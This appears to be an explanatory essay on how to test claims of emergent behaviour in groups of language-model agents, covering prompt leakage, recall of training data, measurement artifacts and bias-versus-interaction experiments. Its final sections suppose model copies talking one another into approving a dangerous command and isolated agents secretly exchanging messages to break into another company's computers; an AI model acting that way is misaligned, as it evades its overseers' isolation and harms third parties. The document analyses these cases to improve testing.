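Researchers sometimes instruct agents to produce the pattern they later report. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 language-model simulations from 350 papers and judged that 50.6 per cent of the prompts determined the outcome in advance. In one study of how beliefs about fake news converge, the researchers had told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". A researcher can test for this by removing or rewording the instruction and changing nothing else. If the pattern disappears, the agents were probably following the instruction. The audit also repeated five experiments under stricter conditions and found that the reported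 group behaviour often vanished or reversed.

The audit found that 91.1 per cent of the work it examined violated at least one of its six principles. That figure overstates the problem for claims about AI agents themselves, because the audit concerns simulations of people. One principle requires agents with varied backgrounds, and another requires a comparison with data about real humans. Neither is necessary to find out whether copies of a model influence one another.

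Rewording the prompt also cannot remove every hint about what to do, since agents need some instructions and any reward is itself a hint. The important question is whether the prompt describes the behaviour of the whole group. The naming game's prompt does not, so agreement across the group goes beyond the instructions.

A model may also recall the pattern from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg showed the naming-game prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the correct strategy, which is to repeat a successful choice. They were less accurate in predicting how the game would end. Researchers usually control for recall by replacing familiar names with invented ones, but Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this would hide the game's structure and suggest inventing a completely new game.

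Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned several models, and all of them responded as if they were playing against a single partner. The models were therefore unlikely to be following a memorized script for a whole population. They add that an agent that knows the game still can't tell which of two equivalent letters will win. Both are good points. They also argue that a committed minority could not overturn a convention if agents were playing the textbook strategy, because that strategy is to keep the winning letter. This is less convincing, since an agent that keeps failing with the old letter has an ordinary reason to try another.

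Invented labels control well for a preference between options, but not for knowledge of the game. A better control for that knowledge is to change the payoffs so that the familiar outcome becomes a mistake, for example by rewarding pairs for choosing different letters. If the group still settled on one letter, its members would probably be repeating a learned pattern.

Models may be recognising experiments more often. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models correctly identified the purpose of a simulation in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent in an earlier check with older models. The audit concludes that the problem grows as models improve. But the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of studies. Also, a model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily use that knowledge when it takes part.

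If people can send instructions to the agents, researchers need to record every message, file and instruction that each agent receives, along with its source. They can then run the same agents again without the human messages and see whether the behaviour returns. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether people prompted the behaviour, which was the problem on Moltbook.

### When the measure creates the jump

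A gradual change in a group can look sudden because of how researchers measure it, so an apparently sudden change does not by itself show that the group's members have organised themselves. This problem became well known through a dispute about single models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example was adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

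In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that some of these jumps disappear if one gives credit for partial success. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an answer has three digits, that the model gets each digit right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability

p × p × p = p³.

We can work backwards from the scores to find p:

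| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied p for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The score for whole answers rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of the model's size at first, and later by about 19. The implied score for single digits rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and later by about 13, so its growth slows. These digit scores are calculated by assuming independent errors, not measured, but they show that the same improvement can look sudden or gradual depending on the scoring method.

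In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report that other studies have questioned how widely Schaeffer's explanation applies. They think the dispute was about the wrong thing, because emergence requires neither a jump nor a surprise. For example, fluid dynamics describes water with a few large-scale variables, whether or not anything changes abruptly. A computer program may start to work only when someone adds the last missing line, but this sudden success is not emergence. They would call an ability emergent only if the model had formed new coarse-grained variables that explain its performance without reference to individual weights.

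Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues call some of the evidence for emergent abilities provocative, but conclude that it is incomplete in every case.

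Their standard is stricter than the one Wei and colleagues used, and it also works well for groups of agents. The test is whether researchers can predict what the group will do from a collective variable, such as the average opinion, without knowing what each agent thinks. This is usually easier to test in a group of agents than inside a network, since researchers can read the agents' messages and count their choices.

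Krakauer and colleagues are also reluctant to call a property emergent if training has effectively programmed it. This is a reasonable warning about what to credit to emergence, because a model trained to add should be able to add. But it concerns how a property came about, and two groups could follow the same large-scale law even if only one had been trained for teamwork.

The choice of measure can mislead in groups as well. Suppose twenty agents each pick option A independently, with the same probability. If that probability is 90 per cent, all twenty pick A in 12 per cent of runs. At 95 per cent, this rises to 36 per cent of runs, and at 99 per cent to 82 per cent. A graph of unanimous runs would rise steeply, although the agents do not influence one another and each agent's probability of picking A has risen by only nine percentage points.

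A real threshold should show up in more than one measure. In a very large group of copying agents whose copying strength b is below the threshold of 1, the time a small imbalance takes to shrink to about a third of its size is

1 / (1 − b) rounds.

The recovery time is 2 rounds at b = 0.5, 10 rounds at b = 0.9 and 100 rounds at b = 0.99. Researchers could therefore check whether a group recovers more slowly as it approaches its supposed threshold. The twenty independent agents would not slow down in this way.

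### Twenty copies choose the same option

Suppose a company gives twenty copies of a model a choice between two suppliers, A and B, and lets them discuss it. All twenty choose A. If each copy had tossed a fair coin, the chance that all twenty would choose the same supplier would be about one in 524,000. So the copies were not tossing fair coins, but they may have agreed because they share a bias or because they influenced one another.

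The table lists four experiments and the results that would support each explanation.

| Experiment | If the copies share a bias | If the copies influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Run each copy alone, with as many calls to the model | Nearly all still choose A | The choices are divided |
| Run many new groups of twenty | Nearly every group chooses A | Each group agrees, but some choose A and others B |
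| Swap the suppliers' names, or the order in which they appear | The choice follows the name or the position | Groups still agree, and either supplier can win |
| Add five copies that always argue for B | The other copies stay with A | Many of the other copies move to B |

The second experiment gives the most informative result. If copies choose independently and have no preference between A and B, the number choosing A in a group of twenty will be between 6 and 14 in about 19 runs out of 20. If the number is nearly always 0 or 20, and both occur often, something makes the members of each group agree. A shared preference for A cannot explain this result, because some groups choose B.

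But something other than the conversation might make the groups unanimous. If the company's program draws the order of the options once for each group, all twenty copies see the same order, and a preference for whichever option comes first will make every group unanimous. Researchers can exclude this by drawing a new order for each copy. They can also test groups whose members receive identical prompts but never communicate. If those groups are unanimous too, the cause lies in the prompts.

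Results will often reflect both individual bias and interaction. Suppose that 80 per cent of copies choose A when they run alone. Twenty independent copies would then all choose A in about 1.2 per cent of runs. If ten groups of twenty interacting copies all choose A unanimously, the bias probably determines which supplier wins, while the discussion produces the unanimity. Testing copies alone can also miss a bias that appears only once they have a history to respond to, as happened with the Llama agents in the naming game.

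If the five advocates for B change the others' minds, the experiment shows that copies can influence one another. It does not prove that they did so in the original discussion, because they might all have chosen A anyway. Comparing groups that talk with groups that do not would show how much the discussion added.

These experiments can show that the agreement comes from interaction, but not that it is strongly emergent, because a researcher who measures how each copy responds to the others may be able to derive the agreement from those responses.

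### What follows for safety

How developers should test a group of agents depends on whether its failures come from a shared bias or from interaction. Suppose three copies of a model vote on whether to run a command, and each wrongly approves a dangerous command 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will approve it about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the copies always make the same errors, the figure is 5 per cent, and the two extra copies add no protection. Developers can discover a shared bias by testing one copy many times, and can reduce it by using different models. If the copies instead talk one another into approving the command, developers may not find the problem by testing single copies.

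Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence in terms of such tests. Let F be true if a system's behaviour meets its specification and false otherwise. Let π₁ and π₂ be the rules by which two agents choose their actions. Emergence occurs when

F(π₁ and π₂ running together) ≠ [F(π₁) and F(π₂)].

In one example from Altmann and colleagues, two simulated agents start in neighbouring rooms joined by a single doorway, and each has to reach a target in the other's room. The researchers prepare each agent without the other present, and each learns to take the shortest path. Each agent would pass a test on its own. When both are present, they reach the doorway at the same moment, because they start equally far from it, and block each other for the rest of the run.

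In Altmann and colleagues' second example, two agents have to collect coins as quickly as possible. One of them heads for a coin that the other reaches first, then follows the other from coin to coin without collecting any. The researchers scattered coins at random in 20 new arrangements, and this kind of wasteful behaviour occurred in 15.

They also found remedies. In the two rooms, sending one agent on a short detour let both reach their targets in 13 steps on average. But they designed the detour for a deadlock they had already seen, and only six of their ten training runs for these agents succeeded. They say the examples are simple and may not capture the complexity of real applications.

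Anyone who looks at the map and counts the steps to the doorway can predict the deadlock. Altmann and colleagues say they focus on the third of Fromm's four types of emergence, which he describes as unpredictable or chaotic, but their first example does not fit that description. It would also fail the surprise test, and it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The agents still get stuck, so interaction can cause a failure that no test of a single agent would detect, even if the failure is not emergent in any demanding sense.

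This is a problem for a proposal by Ronald and Sipper, who wanted companies to review their testing more strictly whenever a product contained emergent technology. Strict testing is a good idea, but surprise is a poor trigger for it. The deadlock would not trigger a review, and engineers may stop being surprised by a technology long before it becomes safe. A better trigger is that agents can affect one another, directly or through shared files, tools and resources. Developers should test such agents together, in groups as large as those they plan to use, since 1,000 of the copying agents can behave differently from 50.

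Suppose that agents that should be isolated from one another find a way to exchange messages and together break into another company's computers. Calling the attack emergent would not help anyone prevent another. Investigators can learn more from the message records, which may show how the agents made contact, which messages came before a change in behaviour and where someone could have cut the connection.
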